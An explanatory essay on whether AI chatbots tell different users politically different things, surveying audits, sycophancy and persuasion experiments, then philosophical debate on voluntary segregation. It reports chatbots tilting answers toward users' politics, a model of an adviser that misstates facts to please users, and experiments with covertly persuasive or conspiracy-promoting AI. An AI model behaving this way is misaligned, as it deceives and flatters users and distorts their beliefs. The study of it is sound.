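Pooling feedback is harder in practice than in the simulation. One company can combine feedback from all its users, but if Democrats favor Claude and Republicans favor Grok, Anthropic and xAI would have to combine theirs, and they are competitors with reasons to keep their data private. Törnberg and colleagues suggest shared reference data and independent audits as alternatives. They also point out that anyone setting a pooled standard has to decide whose preferences count and how much to protect minorities, which raises the problem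 of the outvoted 40 again.

A company can keep users from both parties by having one system give each user somewhat different answers. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) found a small effect of this kind in ChatGPT.

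## Audits of whether AI systems tell different users different things

To test whether an AI system tells different users different things, researchers ask it the same questions on behalf of different users and compare the answers. These audits range from having real people use their own accounts to adding a single sentence to a survey question. The less realistic audits have tended to find larger effects.

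### Real people using their own accounts

Just before the November 2026 midterm elections, Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent election questions through each person's account. The questions covered where the candidates stood, how tariffs had affected the country, whom to vote for and what had happened at local campaign events. The extension sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Participants told the researchers which party they supported, but the researchers didn't pass this on to ChatGPT.

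Two AI models from different companies rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favors the Democratic side) to 3 (favors the Republican side). They received the four answers in random order, with no indication of which ones had used memory.

The researchers asked twice in each setting, which let them subtract random variation, as in the formula for excess difference. The effect of memory is the average gap between one person's answers from different settings, minus the average gap between that person's answers from the same setting.

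By this method, memory changed the slant of answers by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, counting changes in either direction. On average, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party. If slant follows a bell curve, a shift of that size moves an answer from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

The Algorithms+Elections Project found that ChatGPT endorsed a candidate in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers, both with memory on. In one case, ChatGPT recommended that a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy vote for the Democrat, but gave a neutral answer when memory was off. Usually the slant seemed to come from what an answer emphasized. Answers with memory on were also 3 percent shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

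The effect is small, and the project says its analysis is preliminary and the numbers may change. The participants were limited to people willing to let researchers send questions through their accounts. The audit may miss some personalization, because a chatbot can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. It may also miss some because the researchers wrote the questions, and people's own wording may reveal their politics. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that members of an MIT team studying the same problem think it is too early for definitive conclusions about bias.

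### Invented people with planted memories

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested ChatGPT's actual memory feature with invented users. They gave ChatGPT either Republican-leaning or Democratic-leaning opinions on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programs, then asked about other subjects. Answers to the Republican persona mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, while answers to the Democratic persona favored "democracy" and "global". The study was small and relied mainly on reading the answers, so it can't show how much of the difference was random.

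Karadal and Keküllüoğlu repeated political opinions to ChatGPT up to ten times without it saving any to memory. It saved the first one only after they had discussed abortion with it at some length. If memory still works this way, a passing political remark may have no effect on later answers.

### Simulated partisans

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, had one AI model play five characters, from a progressive activist to a right-wing populist, and argue with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines. The characters never named their ideology, and they stopped arguing when they judged that they had convinced the chatbot or never would.

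*AI Pandering* found that the chatbots moved toward the characters' starting views in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. That figure is less alarming because the characters themselves decided when they had won, and some of their views were easy to accept. For example, a chatbot can, without contradicting itself, agree with both the mainstream conservative, who thought elections should be secure and trusted by both parties, and the mainstream liberal, who thought American elections were already overwhelmingly secure.

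Questions of fact are a better test. After each conversation, Bisbee and colleagues asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT flatly said no to the most conservative character about 60 to 70 percent of the time, compared with more than 85 percent for the centrist and liberal characters. In the other cases it typically hedged, for example by acknowledging "concerns" before saying that investigations had found no evidence. When asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, however, ChatGPT said no to practically every character.

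The chatbots also recommended different news sources to liberal and conservative characters. ChatGPT gave the most left-wing character 39 percent of all its recommendations for health-food and vegan restaurants, compared with 20 percent under an even split.

Bisbee and colleagues describe their estimates as an upper bound, because the characters expressed their politics more clearly than most people do. So they also examined 7,674 political conversations between real people and older versions of ChatGPT. They scored the user's wording and ChatGPT's wording from −1 for only liberal terms, such as "undocumented worker", to 1 for only conservative terms, such as "illegal immigrant". When a user's score was 1 point higher, ChatGPT's score was about 0.32 points higher. Some adaptation therefore occurs in real conversations, but repeating a user's terms may just be a way of staying on topic.

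### Six systems with different rules

The political scientist Joan Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems for *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*. In each, a simulated user revealed an opinion in small talk, asked a question on the same topic and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda assigned the opinions at random and kept everything else about the users the same. She counted a refusal to take a position as a result, because a system can treat users differently by answering only some of them.

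The systems differed sharply on abortion.

| System | Response to questions about abortion |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Answered everyone and moved toward each user's view |
| Gemma 4 | Refused to take a position with nearly everyone |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Answered strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time and almost nobody else, without moving toward their view |
| Grok 4.3 | Moved toward conservatives' views but gave liberals centrist answers |

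Average scores would hide these differences. On a scale from 0 (abortion should always be illegal) to 10 (always legal), a system that answers 9 to liberals and 1 to conservatives averages 5. So does a system that answers 5 to everybody, and auditors usually score a refusal as 5 too. Users can't see the differences either, because a liberal whom Claude refuses can't tell that a conservative got an answer.

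On climate change and Nazism, five of the systems gave consistent answers whatever the user thought, while Grok shifted the most toward the views of climate skeptics. But every system moved toward the user's view on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. All of them can therefore adapt their answers to the user, and they hold back on other topics because of how their developers built them. Developers can also change this behavior without warning. An earlier version, Grok 3, had adapted its answers on abortion to liberals as well as conservatives.

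### One sentence about the user

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, used survey questions instead of a conversation. They gave six models 500 multiple-choice questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ, and sometimes added an opening sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question".

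Without such a sentence, each model's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. When the asker was a progressive Democrat, the figure rose to between 85 and 93 percent. When the asker was a conservative Republican, it fell to between 14 and 43 percent, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points depending on the model. Random variation across repeated runs was far too small to explain these shifts.

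The models may have moved less to the left because they already responded to a survey question from an unidentified asker as if it came from someone on the left. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked which answer that asker wanted to hear, the models output the Democratic one 75 percent of the time. A test that seems to measure a model's own politics may therefore partly measure the model's inference about the tester's politics.

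But "as a conservative Republican" can also be read as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the shift. They argue that it can't explain all of it, because the models that leaned furthest left at first also moved furthest right, whereas models with a firm left-wing lean should have moved less. That argument is weak, because if all six models were just following the instruction, they would finish in about the same place, and those that started further left would have moved further to get there.

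### Why the results differ so much

| Audit | Who asked | How the system could learn the user's politics | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms+Elections Project | Real people | From memory of past conversations | Answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's party |
| Bisbee and colleagues | Characters played by an AI model | From an argument over many messages | Chatbots moved toward the user's view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations |
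| *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* | Scripted users | From opinions voiced in small talk | On abortion, anything from universal refusal to mirroring every user |
| Törnberg and Schimmel | Nobody in particular | From one sentence stating it | 28 to 62 points fewer answers closer to Democrats' |

When a prompt states the user's identity, the system doesn't have to infer it. But ChatGPT's memory of a real person may consist mostly of recipes and work emails, and it is hard to guess someone's politics from those.

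Simulated partisans are also more consistent than real people. In several hundred thousand real conversations, Bisbee and colleagues found only 39 users who called themselves liberal and three who called themselves conservative.

Long arguments give a system more evidence about the user and more pressure to agree. Timoneda cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which sustained argument produced two to three times as much sycophancy as a direct question. But Törnberg and Schimmel got large shifts from one sentence, so a long argument isn't essential.

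The measurement methods also exaggerate the contrast. A model that must pick one survey option can show a change only by switching to another, whereas a few paragraphs about a Senate race can change slightly in emphasis. A percentage of conversations also can't be compared directly with a number of standard deviations.

The Princeton audit is therefore the best guide to what ordinary ChatGPT users receive, while the other audits show what can happen when someone announces their politics or argues at length. In all of these cases, users can be told different things without switching to a different AI system.

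### An adviser that wants to please

The harm from a tilted answer depends partly on whether the user recognizes the tilt. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, model an AI adviser that has more information than the user about some fact. Its objective rewards both accuracy and how well off the user feels, which gives it an incentive to tilt its advice toward what the user would like to believe.

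In an example with invented numbers, a planned tram line has a 50 percent chance of paying for itself, and the adviser knows whether it will. If it will, the adviser always tells a supporter so. If it won't, the adviser admits this 60 percent of the time and 40 percent of the time says that it will.

A naive supporter believes whatever the adviser says. The adviser tells them that the line will pay 70 percent of the time, although it does so only half the time. If the adviser tilts equally far the other way for a naive opponent, the opponent hears 30 percent. Their beliefs then differ by 40 percentage points, even though the facts are the same.

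A sophisticated supporter knows about the tilt. Good news is true 50 of every 70 times they hear it, so they consider it about 71 percent likely to be true. They are no longer too optimistic on average, but an honest adviser would have left them certain. The adviser now gives the same message about every good line and many of the bad ones, so even a skeptical supporter can't tell which lines are good. This is why Egorov and Sonin find that even users who know about the tilt learn less.

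Their model also implies that better-informed people get more accurate and less tilted advice. More sophisticated users interpret advice better, but their sophistication can make the advice itself worse. Tilted advice does not always drive people apart, because it can still contain useful information. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), using a moderately sycophantic AI made people's choices less polarized.

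The usual fear about echo chambers is that people hear what they both want to believe and already believe. Egorov and Sonin find that the distortion matters most when those two things differ. Suppose a tram line will carry 10,000 passengers a day, and two supporters would both like it to carry 20,000. Ann already expects 20,000, but Bob expects 10,000. Each ends up believing a number halfway between their earlier expectation and the adviser's report. The adviser chooses the report r, in thousands, that makes this sum as small as possible:

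(r − 10)² + (20 − b)²

Here b is what the user ends up believing, also in thousands. The first term penalizes inaccuracy, and the second penalizes disappointing the user.

The best report is 12,000 for Ann and 14,000 for Bob. Ann's own optimism already keeps her fairly happy, so the adviser can be more accurate with her. Her estimate falls from 20,000 to 16,000, which is closer to the truth. Bob's estimate was correct before the advice, which raises it to 12,000.

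If real systems behave like this, audits with simulated partisans may miss the worst cases, because the simulated partisans mostly believe what suits their politics. Egorov and Sonin suggest varying a user's stated preferences and prior beliefs separately. This would show how closely an AI's advice follows the facts, even when researchers can't change the facts themselves. For example, an auditor could simulate two supporters of the same party, one who says they trust its claims about crime and one who says they doubt them.

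## What conversations with AI do to beliefs

When a chatbot gives people different answers, they lose shared facts only if they believe the answers. Many experiments since 2024 have tested this by measuring people's opinions before and after they talk to a chatbot. A chatbot could make people's views diverge by agreeing with each of them, or converge by giving them all the same evidence.

### Chatbots that agree with the user

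*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people more extreme in their attitudes and more certain of them. A chatbot that challenged their beliefs had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic chatbot and considered it unbiased, but thought the one that challenged them was highly biased.

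Attitudes changed because the sycophantic chatbot presented facts from one side, much as members of a like-minded group hear mostly arguments they already favor. Its flattery made the conversation more enjoyable but didn't change attitudes.

Ordinary chatbots are less one-sided. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* notes that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on political attitudes. In its own experiment, 1,500 people each faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or whether to support a policy. They said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding.

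The ordinary chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but people who leaned in opposite directions still ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chat. One possible reason is that about three in eight arguments opposed the user, and some of those may have been new to them. A more sycophantic version had no detectable effect on the gap compared with no chat, and people found it less useful and less enjoyable. People may prefer a chatbot that agrees with them to one that argues, but only up to a point.

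Another experiment casts doubt on whether agreement makes people more certain. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told an AI to strengthen some people's views and weaken others'. The conversations lowered people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days but showed no sign of raising it.

Agreement may have more effect when people are testing a guess. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked people to find a hidden rule about numbers. Suppose the rule is "any three rising numbers" and someone guesses "even numbers that go up by two". A chatbot that offers 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24 seems to confirm the guess, while 3, 7, 20 would expose the mistake because it fits the rule but not the guess. The 105 people who used an ordinary version of GPT became more confident without getting closer to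 the actual rule.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied personal conflicts rather than political opinions. Across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* reports that the researchers attribute this to the AI seldom mentioning the other person's perspective.

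This resembles the charge that people who move to like-minded towns become worse at settling disputes with outsiders. But Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with a less agreeable one, so they can't show whether people would have behaved better without any AI. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, studied 3,075 people, some for three weeks, and found that sycophantic AI changed how users approached their closest relationships. It is unknown whether sycophantic AI also makes people less patient with political opponents.

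### Chatbots with a hidden slant

A chatbot can also favor one party regardless of the user's own views. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot without telling them about its slant. In one task, participants divided a city's money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans, and could revise their budget after talking to the chatbot.

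Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share of funding by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot raised education's share by 5 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. People who noticed the chatbot's slant were still swayed by it.

If people choose chatbots by party, the cases where the chatbot and the user already agreed are more relevant. In the budget task, users who agreed with their chatbot also moved further toward their own side than users of a neutral chatbot did. In a separate task on little-known policies, a like-minded chatbot made people more opposed to the other side's policies but no more supportive of their own side's. Fisher and colleagues measured these changes right after the conversations, so they may not have lasted.

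AI can be very persuasive when it openly argues for something. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found in 18,978 conversations that AI persuaded people more effectively than championship debaters and professional canvassers, mainly by supplying more information faster. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. Democrats lean toward Claude and Republicans toward Grok, so the same amount of slant in both systems might move one party's supporters more than the other's.

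Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that such power has not appeared outside experiments. The most realistic test so far supports him. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

- a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up
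- an ordinary chatbot
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points, but it came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force people into a persuasive conversation.

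This is reassuring about a chatbot that slips politics into everyday tasks, but less so about people who seek out political arguments. Someone who asks a chatbot to argue for their party's tax plan has chosen an openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot also argued against people's views, whereas a system chosen for its politics would mostly support those views.

### Chatbots that argue with evidence

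*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that AI can bring people closer to shared facts. In the study, 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which used evidence to answer each person's reasons for believing it. Belief fell by about 20 percent, and the effect remained two months later.

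The journal *Science* has since published an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error added stray rows to the public data. The researchers report that the corrected results are much the same. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Brendan Nyhan, who also led the Facebook experiment on like-minded sources, has reproduced the findings with his students in two independent experiments.

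The original team also repeated the result and looked for its cause in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), in which 2,193 believers talked to different versions of the chatbot. Shortening its answers or presenting the exchange as a debate did not detectably weaken the effect, but removing the facts did.

The same ability can spread falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 people talk with an AI that was told to argue for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The table gives the average change in belief on a 0–100 scale.

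| Participants | Instructions to the AI | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Believers, experiment 1 | Argue against the theory with evidence | −10.9 |
| Believers, experiment 1 | Argue against it without evidence | −3.8 |
| Believers, experiment 2 | Argue against it with evidence | −14.6 |
| Believers, experiment 2 | Send one message against it | −11.8 |
| Believers, experiment 2 | Talk about something else | −1.4 |
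| Unsure, standard GPT-4o | Argue against the theory | −12.9 |
| Unsure, standard GPT-4o | Argue for it | +11.9 |
| Unsure, GPT-4o told to be accurate | Argue against it | −11.0 |
| Unsure, GPT-4o told to be accurate | Argue for it | +4.6 |

Without the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o moved people toward a conspiracy theory about as far as it moved others away, and nearly a quarter of its checkable claims for the theories were false. The instruction cut that share to about 6 percent, but belief still rose by 4.6 points, perhaps because selected true facts can mislead, as they can on partisan television. After a second conversation that corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. The newer GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories.

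Accurate AI systems can therefore bring people closer to agreement on the facts. But if some people choose a system that defends their side's false claims, the same persuasive ability could move their beliefs further from everyone else's.

Evidence is scarcer for new events, when people most need to agree on what happened. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. In both cases, a conversation with an AI about the conspiracy theories lowered belief in them by about 7 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic. Follow-ups one to two months later, about other events, gave mixed results.

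AI can also help people agree on what to do. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024), small groups of British people wrote down their opinions on divisive issues. An AI system drafted a statement for each group, the members criticized it, and the system revised it. People preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterward. But this works only if people on both sides accept the same system as a mediator, which they might not do if each side had its own.

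People whose opinions become more moderate may not come to respect their opponents more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle et al., 2025) found that AI messages could moderate some people's attitudes but had weaker and inconsistent effects on how they viewed the other side.

### When a chatbot has a partisan reputation

A correction is less convincing when it seems to come from the political party one opposes. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favored the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party.

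Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning it fell by 0.86, or 28 percent less. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34 to 22 percent. People who read the warning wrote more, argued back more, and were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds didn't detectably weaken its effect. This is compatible with the finding above, because the test could reliably detect only a loss of more than half the effect and could easily have missed one of 28 percent. People also may not see an openly persuasive AI as belonging to the other party.

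If Claude became known as the Democrats' chatbot and Grok as the Republicans', each would keep most of its ability to correct the other side's misconceptions, but fewer people from that side would use it. People would then depend on their own side's chatbot to correct them, and companies might hesitate to let it do so because users tend to see a chatbot that disagrees with them as biased.

A partisan chatbot that disagrees with its own side could be useful. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), researchers gave a chatbot a party identity and had it discuss political issues with Democrats and Republicans. Polarization fell when the chatbot defied expectations by disagreeing with people from its own party or agreeing with people from the other one.

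### Everyone using the same few systems

If most people relied on a few similar systems, their opinions might instead become too alike. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model how an AI system and its users could convince one another of something false. The system learns what users believe and repeats it to them. Users mistake this for independent evidence and become more confident, and the system then learns from their greater confidence.

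In the model, people also keep making their own observations, which would eventually lead them to the truth. The feedback prevents this if:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is the weight the system gives each user's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives the system's belief. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as just as trustworthy as one's own. If 100 people use one system and both weights are 0.15, then (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 2.25, and the whole group settles on a false belief.

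The formula gives one argument for separate systems. If the same 100 people were split into groups of ten, each with a system that learned only from that group, each product would be 0.225, and everybody would reach the truth. This benefit disappears if people trust a smaller, like-minded system so much more that the weights rise above about 0.32. Groups could then lock in false beliefs, and different groups could settle on different ones. Qiu and colleagues also point out that fact-checking can counteract the feedback, as can abilities an AI system doesn't learn from people.

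They looked for signs of this in records of real ChatGPT conversations. The range of concepts in users' messages fell suddenly after some new versions came out and stayed lower, but in other cases it grew. The evidence is weak because a new version can change who uses ChatGPT and for what, and a narrower range of concepts in messages doesn't prove that people's beliefs have become more alike.

Experiments give more direct evidence that a single system can make people more alike. In Fisher and colleagues' study, even the neutral chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans toward the liberal position on policies that liberals usually support. The convergence in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* was partly an improvement, since accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a right answer. But choices also converged on questions of taste and values, where no answer is correct for everyone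 and people may be giving up preferences that suited them.

### Years with a chosen system

No experiment has yet measured the effects of spending years with an AI system that people chose themselves. The longest period of use in these studies was eight weeks, and in that study Velez and colleagues assigned the chatbots. The study of conspiracy beliefs found that the effect of one conversation can last two months, but it did not test the effect of hundreds of conversations.

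Small effects might accumulate. If every eight weeks of covert argument added another 0.034 standard deviations, the total after a year would be about 0.22. But the effects might also fade between conversations, or stop growing once people had heard all the arguments. People who choose a system for its politics may already agree with it, which leaves less room for change, but they may also trust it more and ask it about politics more often.

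Comparing Grok users with Claude users wouldn't show whether the systems changed their beliefs, because the two groups differed before they chose. A better test would let people pick a system and then pay a random half to use a different one for a year or more, much as Broockman and Kalla paid Fox News viewers to watch CNN. It would also need to follow people new to AI because, as with X's algorithm, taking a chatbot away from a long-time user may not undo its earlier effects.

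## Arguments of principle for and against separation

Even a ten-year experiment of that kind would not settle whether people should be free to separate. Someone who regards choosing whom to associate with as a basic right may accept that separation leaves a country with fewer shared facts and still support it. Others may object to segregation as unjust even where it makes nobody poorer.

### A society of islands

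In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas defends people's freedom to leave their communities, without claiming that the communities they form will be good. He describes a free society as an archipelago of competing and overlapping jurisdictions. Any island may have strict or illiberal rules, but the society as a whole is liberal because people can found islands and leave them.

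Kukathas's main reason is conscience. According to *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2003), he thinks that people suffer when others force them to act against their conscience, and that toleration keeps the peace. He also denies that everyone needs to question their way of life. His example is a Muslim fisherman in Kelantan, Malaysia, who knows little of the outside world but has family, friends, pride in his skills and a religion that gives his life meaning. Such a man may have an interest in avoiding challenges to his beliefs. If so, critics who complain that like-minded towns shut out opposing views are objecting to something some residents reasonably want.

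The obvious worry is that people may be trapped in a community that mistreats them. Kukathas (2001) addresses this by comparing two imaginary societies. In the Federation of Liberty, nobody may use force against a community that leaves outsiders alone, even if it mistreats its own members. Members who escape can stay away, but outsiders may not go in to free the others. In the Union of Liberty, every community must respect its members' freedom, so a central authority has to decide what freedom requires and enforce it. Kukathas admits that the Federation could even contain slavery, but he still prefers it because the most powerful groups would probably take control of the Union's central authority and leave dissenters with nowhere to go.

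Norton would also tolerate illiberal groups, but only if members can really leave, which in a modern Western country means that everyone gets an education and could make a living elsewhere. Baccarini and Perhat similarly argue in *Living According to Conscience* that a right to leave is not enough if people lack the capability to use it. Kukathas would find this condition hard to reject, since he relies on exit to make harsh communities tolerable. But somebody would have to inspect the schools, which would bring back a small version of the authority he fears.

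People can also lack an exit because of how those outside their group treat them. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) imagines white residents who shun a family and ostracize any white neighbor who won't join in. Each uses an ordinary freedom to choose their company, but together they could maintain an apartheid-like order that some citizens cannot escape.

### A choice that counts

In *Foot Voting, Federalism, and Political Freedom*, Somin (2014) bases his moral case for foot voting on political freedom. He puts the chance that one vote decides an American presidential election at about 1 in 60 million, and argues that nobody would call a person religiously free if they had only that chance of deciding which religion to practice. A family that chooses a town, by contrast, usually gets to live there.

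People have a reason to choose a community carefully because their choice counts. Just after the 2010 election, only 42 percent of Americans knew that the Republicans had won the House of Representatives but not the Senate. Yet in the early 20th century, millions of poor Black southerners found out that conditions were better in the North and moved there, although most had little schooling and southern governments often tried to keep them ignorant.

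The comparison with religion is imperfect. One person's religion need not bind anyone else, but a law binds everyone in the place, and no single citizen can expect to decide it. Movers are also limited to the governments that exist, as Somin acknowledges. He claims a substantial presumption in favor of foot voting, which other considerations can outweigh, and he rejects the idea that it should replace democracy.

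Sameness within communities may even have a benefit. Somin argues on The Volokh Conspiracy that it can make communities more distinct from one another, as happened to the two towns once people sorted by their views on Sunday opening. Somin (2024) points out in *Unity Through Diversity* that decentralization can also reduce conflict where people rarely or never move. But variety among towns is of little use to someone who can't leave their own.

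### The case for integration, step by step

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in *The Imperative of Integration* (2010), argues that justice requires Americans to end racial segregation, including segregation that no law imposes. Her argument has six steps:

1. Justice requires equal access to opportunity for people of every race, and democracy requires officials who respond and answer equally to all citizens.
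2. Much opportunity depends on where people live and whom they know, since neighbors and acquaintances pass on skills, job openings, business contacts and political influence.
3. Segregation cuts disadvantaged groups off from these advantages. It also reinforces stereotypes, which lead to discrimination.
4. Officials know less about how their decisions affect people they never meet, and segregation lets them harm those people without having to answer to them.
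5. Other remedies cannot repair all of this while the groups remain apart.
6. Justice and democracy therefore require integration.

Anderson's example of a homebuyer shows why she doesn't accept free choice as a defense of segregation. A middle-class Black woman can afford a house in a white neighborhood but expects hostility there, so she buys in a poorer Black neighborhood. Someone who looked only at her income would say she had turned down an opportunity. Anderson replies that a white buyer with the same income could have taken it without facing that hostility.

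The evidence on poor children and their richer neighbors supports the second and third steps, but the fourth is less secure. Krishnamurthy, in *Anderson on Democratic Ideals and Racial Integration*, finds three assumptions behind it: that people understand their own group's interests best, that they can explain them to others, and that others will listen. She doubts that explaining is always enough. Talking to other women had not shown her why breastfeeding rights mattered so much, and she understood only after having a baby. She recommends using stories and art and cultivating empathy, alongside integration.

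One of Anderson's examples also does not fit the fourth step well. She describes the 1963 civil rights demonstrations in Birmingham, Alabama, as a lesson to the public that led to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. But many white Americans learned it from television, without meeting the protesters. Knowledge can therefore spread between segregated groups, though in that case it took mass protest and police violence to get people's attention.

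The argument depends mostly on its fifth step, because mixing people may not be the best cure for inequality even if segregation causes it. Anderson thinks mixing is indispensable, and according to the Jesuit Social Research Institute, she considers investment in segregated neighborhoods and stricter enforcement of discrimination law insufficient. The philosophers Iris Marion Young and Tommie Shelby disagree with her on this point.

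### Staying together and getting a fair share

Under Young's ideal of "differentiated solidarity", people may live among their own group as long as they don't exclude others or keep them from opportunities, and are open to people who remain different from them. As the philosopher Laurie Shrage explains, Young thinks integration programs usually disrupt the lives of the excluded group and leave the dominant group in peace, and that the excluded group usually gets blamed when a program fails. Young thinks segregation is wrong because it deprives people, and that living apart is not wrong in itself.

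Shelby applies a similar view to poor Black neighborhoods in *Dark Ghettos* (2016). He argues that their residents have a right to good schools, health care and jobs where they already live. He considers it unjust to offer these only to people willing to leave their friends and churches and put up with hostile white neighbors. His "egalitarian pluralism" would tax the affluent to improve poor neighborhoods, enforce laws against housing discrimination, and end zoning that keeps apartment buildings out of wealthy suburbs. It neither requires nor forbids Black residents to stay together.

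Shelby condemns white self-segregation but defends the right of Black residents to live among other Black people. These positions are consistent because white residents who keep others out are guarding an unfair advantage, while Black residents who stay together may be protecting themselves from mistreatment. In *Racial Integration and Devaluation*, Matthew goes further and argues that Black Americans should reject integration because it would lead them to absorb more of others' contempt for them.

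Shrage replies that integrationists mainly want to give Black families the choices white families have, and do not plan to put the same racial mix in every neighborhood. She also thinks Shelby focuses too much on what disadvantaged people may do and too little on what advantaged people must do. She discusses a proposal by the historian Richard Rothstein to withhold a tax deduction from homeowners in exclusive white neighborhoods until their communities take steps to desegregate.

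In *Integration, Community, and the Medical Model of Social Injustice* (2019), the philosopher Alex Madva leans toward Shelby's position but thinks both sides misuse the evidence. He argues that Anderson overstates the case for housing vouchers. He also argues that she dismisses the failure of many integration programs by saying that discrimination and political opposition prevented a fair test, although any future program would face the same obstacles. Madva describes a recurring pattern in which integrationists stop affordable housing in a poor area because it would concentrate poverty, no wealthier area accepts it, and nobody builds it.

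Shelby treats the mixed results of integration as a reason to prefer investing in poor communities, but he offers almost no evidence for this alternative, and its results are also mixed. One American trial of cash payments found almost no benefit beyond the money itself, and billions of dollars for failing schools produced no measurable gain in test scores, but a trial that turned vacant lots into green spaces reduced violent crime. Madva recommends running many small experiments with both integration and investment and expanding those that work.

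Investment in the rebuilt public housing projects helped children, as Shelby would hope, but the gains depended on better-off children nearby, as Anderson would expect. Rebuilding also displaced the original tenants, the kind of disruption that Young objected to.

### What the disagreement depends on

Much of Somin's case depends on whether poor people can afford to leave. He points out that households with incomes under $5,000 a year are twice as likely to move between states as the general population. But some of them may move because they have lost a job or a home, and Quillian found that most moves out of poor neighborhoods ended in other poor neighborhoods. Frequent moving is therefore weak evidence of real choice. Somin accepts that people cannot take land with them, so landowners need other protection. Kukathas's argument is less vulnerable to these objections, because he values exit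 as a limit on power, even if some people find leaving much harder than others do.

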